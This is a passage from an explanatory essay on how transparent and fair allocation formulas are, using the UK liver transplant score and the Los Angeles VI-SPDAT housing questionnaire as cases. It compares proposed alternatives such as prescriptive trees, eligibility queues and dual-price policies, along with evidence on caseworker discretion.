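Probing the calculator also can't show whether its predictions are true. Meredith could see that a higher age raised the score, but she could not learn from the calculator whether older patients really die that much sooner, or how much they gain after year five. Someone who wants to repair the formula needs to know whether the problem is inaccurate predictions, which better waiting-list data might fix, or the five-year cutoff, which requires a longer survival period or a deliberate adjustment for age.

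### What the health service changed

The service updated the score's estimates on 4 October 2022, after the cancer problem came to light. NHS Blood and Transplant also made a smaller correction on 23 May 2023, according to its report on the scheme's first 90 months. It set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the factor had been statistically significant. An engineer can make this kind of correction to a regression model in minutes, which is an advantage of using one.

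The 2022 revision kept the five-year limit. In 2024 Allen and colleagues defended the scheme, saying it had met its objectives, and promised that the service would investigate any sign that the scheme disadvantaged some patients. A formal review followed, and the service presented draft recommendations to patients in webinars in September 2025. PSC Support, a charity for people with a chronic bile duct disease, advertised the webinars in *NLOS* (2025).

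In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked the service to review the age weighting, take quality of life into account, publish the results of its consultation, have the calculation peer reviewed and explain it clearly to the public. Seven years after the launch, then, patients who follow the scheme closely still did not consider it transparent.

The review is now complete. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin*, Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford will lead the work of implementing it. Rowe appears to be the I. A. Rowe who co-wrote the *Lancet* letter. In late 2025, the service's statisticians wrote that they were helping to evaluate and introduce changes "to make sure that no patients are disadvantaged" (NHS Blood and Transplant, 2025). It is still unclear how much the changes will help younger patients.

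### A questionnaire for housing

Los Angeles County has more than 75,000 homeless people and about 28,600 units of permanent housing for them, many already occupied. For years, its staff have used a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT to help decide who gets what. Applicants answer questions about such things as disabilities and housing history, and the answers add up to a score from 0 to 17. The developer's recommended cut-offs are simple:

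| Score | Recommended help |
|---|---|
| 8–17 | Permanent supportive housing, the most intensive kind |
| 4–7 | Rapid rehousing, a short-term rent subsidy |
| 0–3 | Services only |

This is much easier to follow than the liver score. An applicant who scores 9 can see which kind of housing the rule recommends, and a caseworker can explain why. But the applicant can't tell from the score whether or when she will get a place in permanent supportive housing. The training records in *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) had only about 9 such places for every 100 people assessed. People who got one between 2015 and 2019 had waited about nine months to a year on average, depending on the type.

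The cut-offs also don't measure outcomes. They were not derived from data on which kind of housing helps whom, or from the number of places available. Supportive housing went to different racial groups at nearly equal rates, but Black residents became homeless again more often, which nobody could have predicted from the table. OrgCode, the company that developed the questionnaire, called for alternatives in 2020.

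Researchers have proposed three kinds of replacement and tested them on past records. Their studies do not include results from using any of them to house people.

### Trees, queues and prices

A *prescriptive tree* looks like the ambulance tree, except that each leaf recommends a kind of help. It might split first on whether someone has been homeless for over a year, then on whether she has a disability, and end at "supportive housing". *Learning Optimal Prescriptive Trees from Observational Data* (2021) describes how to find the tree with the best expected outcomes. "Optimal" means it has been proven that no tree does better for the people in the training data, though another tree might do better for new applicants.

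An applicant could trace her path and see which answer made the difference. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) treats readability as one of several qualities that officials can trade against fairness and good outcomes. Officials use the researchers' software to compare pairs of policies, including their effects as well as their rules, and choose the one they prefer. The software uses pairs because officials can choose between two policies more easily than they can state all their priorities.

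A basic prescriptive tree doesn't model the arrival of people and housing. If its leaves assign 20 people in 100 to supportive housing but only 9 places are available, the tree alone doesn't determine which 11 go without or how long the others wait.

*Eligibility queues* address this. Rahmattalabi, Vayanos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Resource Allocation Policies from Observational Data*, studied homeless young people in 16 US communities, using a youth version of the questionnaire. Their method works as follows:

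1. Small trees divide people into groups that benefit by similar amounts from each kind of housing. In one example, a tree for supportive housing splits the scores after 6 and 10, and a tree for rapid rehousing splits them after 8. Together they give four groups: 0–6, 7–8, 9–10 and 11–17.
2. Each group becomes a queue.
3. An optimiser decides which kinds of housing each queue may receive, given how fast people and places arrive.
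4. When a place becomes free, it goes to whoever has waited longest in the queues eligible for it.

These are the estimated results:

| Policy | Stable exits from homelessness | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended cut-offs | 63% | 182 days |
| One queue for everyone | 66% | 143 days |
| Assignments actually made | 73% | 157 days |
| Eligibility queues | 75% | 143 days |

The official cut-offs did worse than ignoring the score. They reserve rapid rehousing for scores of 4 to 7, but the researchers estimate that it helps people with higher scores most. Another readable rule did much better on paper, so readability does not explain the cut-offs' poor performance.

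An applicant would know on arrival which kinds of housing she could receive, and that nobody behind her with the same eligibility would overtake her. She would not know which kind would become available first. The fairest version also uses race, making Black applicants with middling scores eligible for supportive housing when others with the same scores are not. When the researchers required the same eligibility for every race, the estimated success rate for the worst-off racial group fell from 76% to 73%. Because the rule is written down, everyone can see this choice and argue about it.

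*Dual-price policies*, which Tang and colleagues propose, give each kind of housing a price that reflects what other people could gain from it. The software estimates each applicant's chance of staying out of homelessness with each kind of help, subtracts the price, and puts her in the queue with the highest result. The Whittle index also sets a price on a scarce resource, but it ranks people for one resource instead of matching them to several. Suppose rapid rehousing has a price of 0.05 and supportive housing 0.20:

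| | No housing | Rapid rehousing | Supportive housing | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 0.50 | 0.58 − 0.05 = 0.53 | 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 | Supportive housing |
| Applicant B | 0.60 | 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65 | 0.78 − 0.20 = 0.58 | Rapid rehousing |

Supportive housing would help B most, but it would raise her chance by only 0.18, less than its price. Past data determine the prices. If too many people would join a queue, its price has to rise until the number who would join roughly matches the supply.

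Tang and colleagues set the prices using people assessed from 2015 to 2017 and tested the policy on those assessed in 2018 and 2019. They counted a success when someone had no recorded return to homelessness within two years. The policy's estimated success rate was 62.53%, compared with 59.46% for the actual assignments and 59.80% for score cut-offs chosen from past data. That is about 500 more people a year. With no housing for anyone, the rate would have been 54.25%, so the policy would have increased the benefit of the same housing by more than half compared with the actual assignments.

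The readable cut-offs would therefore perform about 2.7 percentage points worse than prices. But both policies depend on estimates of how people would have fared with help they never received. Those estimates came from another model and could be wrong if caseworkers based their choices on something missing from the records.

Caseworkers could explain the subtraction to B in a minute. They would find it harder to explain the 0.78, which may come from a large statistical model. The policy also uses records other than the questionnaire, such as employment status, and these accounted for its differences from past assignments. B might therefore not find the reason for the decision in her answers.

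| Method | What an applicant or caseworker can tell | What stays unclear | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score cut-offs | The recommended kind of help | Whether there will be a place, and whether it will help | Used in many communities |
| Prescriptive tree | Which answers led to the recommendation | Whether there are enough places | Proposal |
| Eligibility queues | Which kinds of housing are open to her, and the order of service | Which place will come first | Proposal |
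| Dual prices | Her queue, and the price of each kind of housing | How the model estimated her chances | Proposal |

### When caseworkers depart from the rule

In Los Angeles, a caseworker makes the match using the score as a guide, so someone who knows every cut-off may still fail to predict what the caseworker will do. By contrast, doctors could not override the liver score and it had no appeals process, according to the *Financial Times*.

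In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) examined how caseworkers allocate help without a formula. They used records of 12,715 households in St. Louis, Missouri, from 2007 to 2014, before the city adopted vulnerability scores. First they trained decision trees of at most four levels to predict which kind of help each household received. One kind was transitional housing, which is longer-term and more intensive. Given a household that received it and one that didn't, the tree ranked the recipient higher 87% of the time. For emergency shelter, the figure was 76%.

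About a quarter of the decisions did not match the trees' predictions, and the researchers treat these as caseworkers using discretion. In 688 cases, caseworkers gave a household transitional housing when the trees predicted a shelter. These households stood to benefit more from the change than a random group with the same prediction. In 749 cases, caseworkers did the reverse, and those households did not lose significantly more than a random group would have. Both kinds of exception mostly involved less vulnerable households.

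Caseworkers had no access to the benefit estimates, so this is encouraging evidence for their judgement. But "discretion" may be too strong a word. A larger model predicted both kinds of help with about 94% accuracy on the same ranking measure, so many apparent exceptions may have followed a consistent pattern too complicated for four levels to capture. The benefits are also model estimates, as in Los Angeles.

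The youth data also support this conclusion. Communities' actual assignments had an estimated success rate of 73%, ten percentage points higher than strict use of the cut-offs. Shortages and local rules may explain some of the difference, but enforcing the published rule more strictly might have made the service easier to understand but worse at housing people.

Discretion can also hide patterns that a written rule would expose. One of the St. Louis trees assigns transitional housing to low-income households headed by a man if he is under 23 or has called the hotline before, while a household headed by a woman qualifies if she is under 19. No agency had published such a rule. The tree only summarises past decisions, so it doesn't prove that caseworkers reasoned this way, but it gives managers a specific difference to investigate.

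### Inputs, rules and effects

People can understand a published formula's inputs and rule without being able to predict its effects on a population. Lipton's decomposability concerns the inputs and his simulatability concerns the rule, but neither covers the population effects. The VI-SPDAT has plain questions and a rule that fits on a card, yet its readers could not foresee that people would do better in a single queue. The liver score's inputs are mostly familiar medical facts and its weights have sensible signs, yet it disadvantaged patients with cancer for years.

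A formula's effects are harder to predict because they depend on everyone else who is waiting and on what becomes available. A service can estimate them by simulating its rule on a realistic population, then report who gains and who loses by age, diagnosis and race. It could do the same with a neural network. The liver score's designers simulated its effects before introducing it, but they chose between candidate formulas by counting deaths on the waiting list and total years of life. Those totals could improve even if younger patients or patients with cancer did worse.
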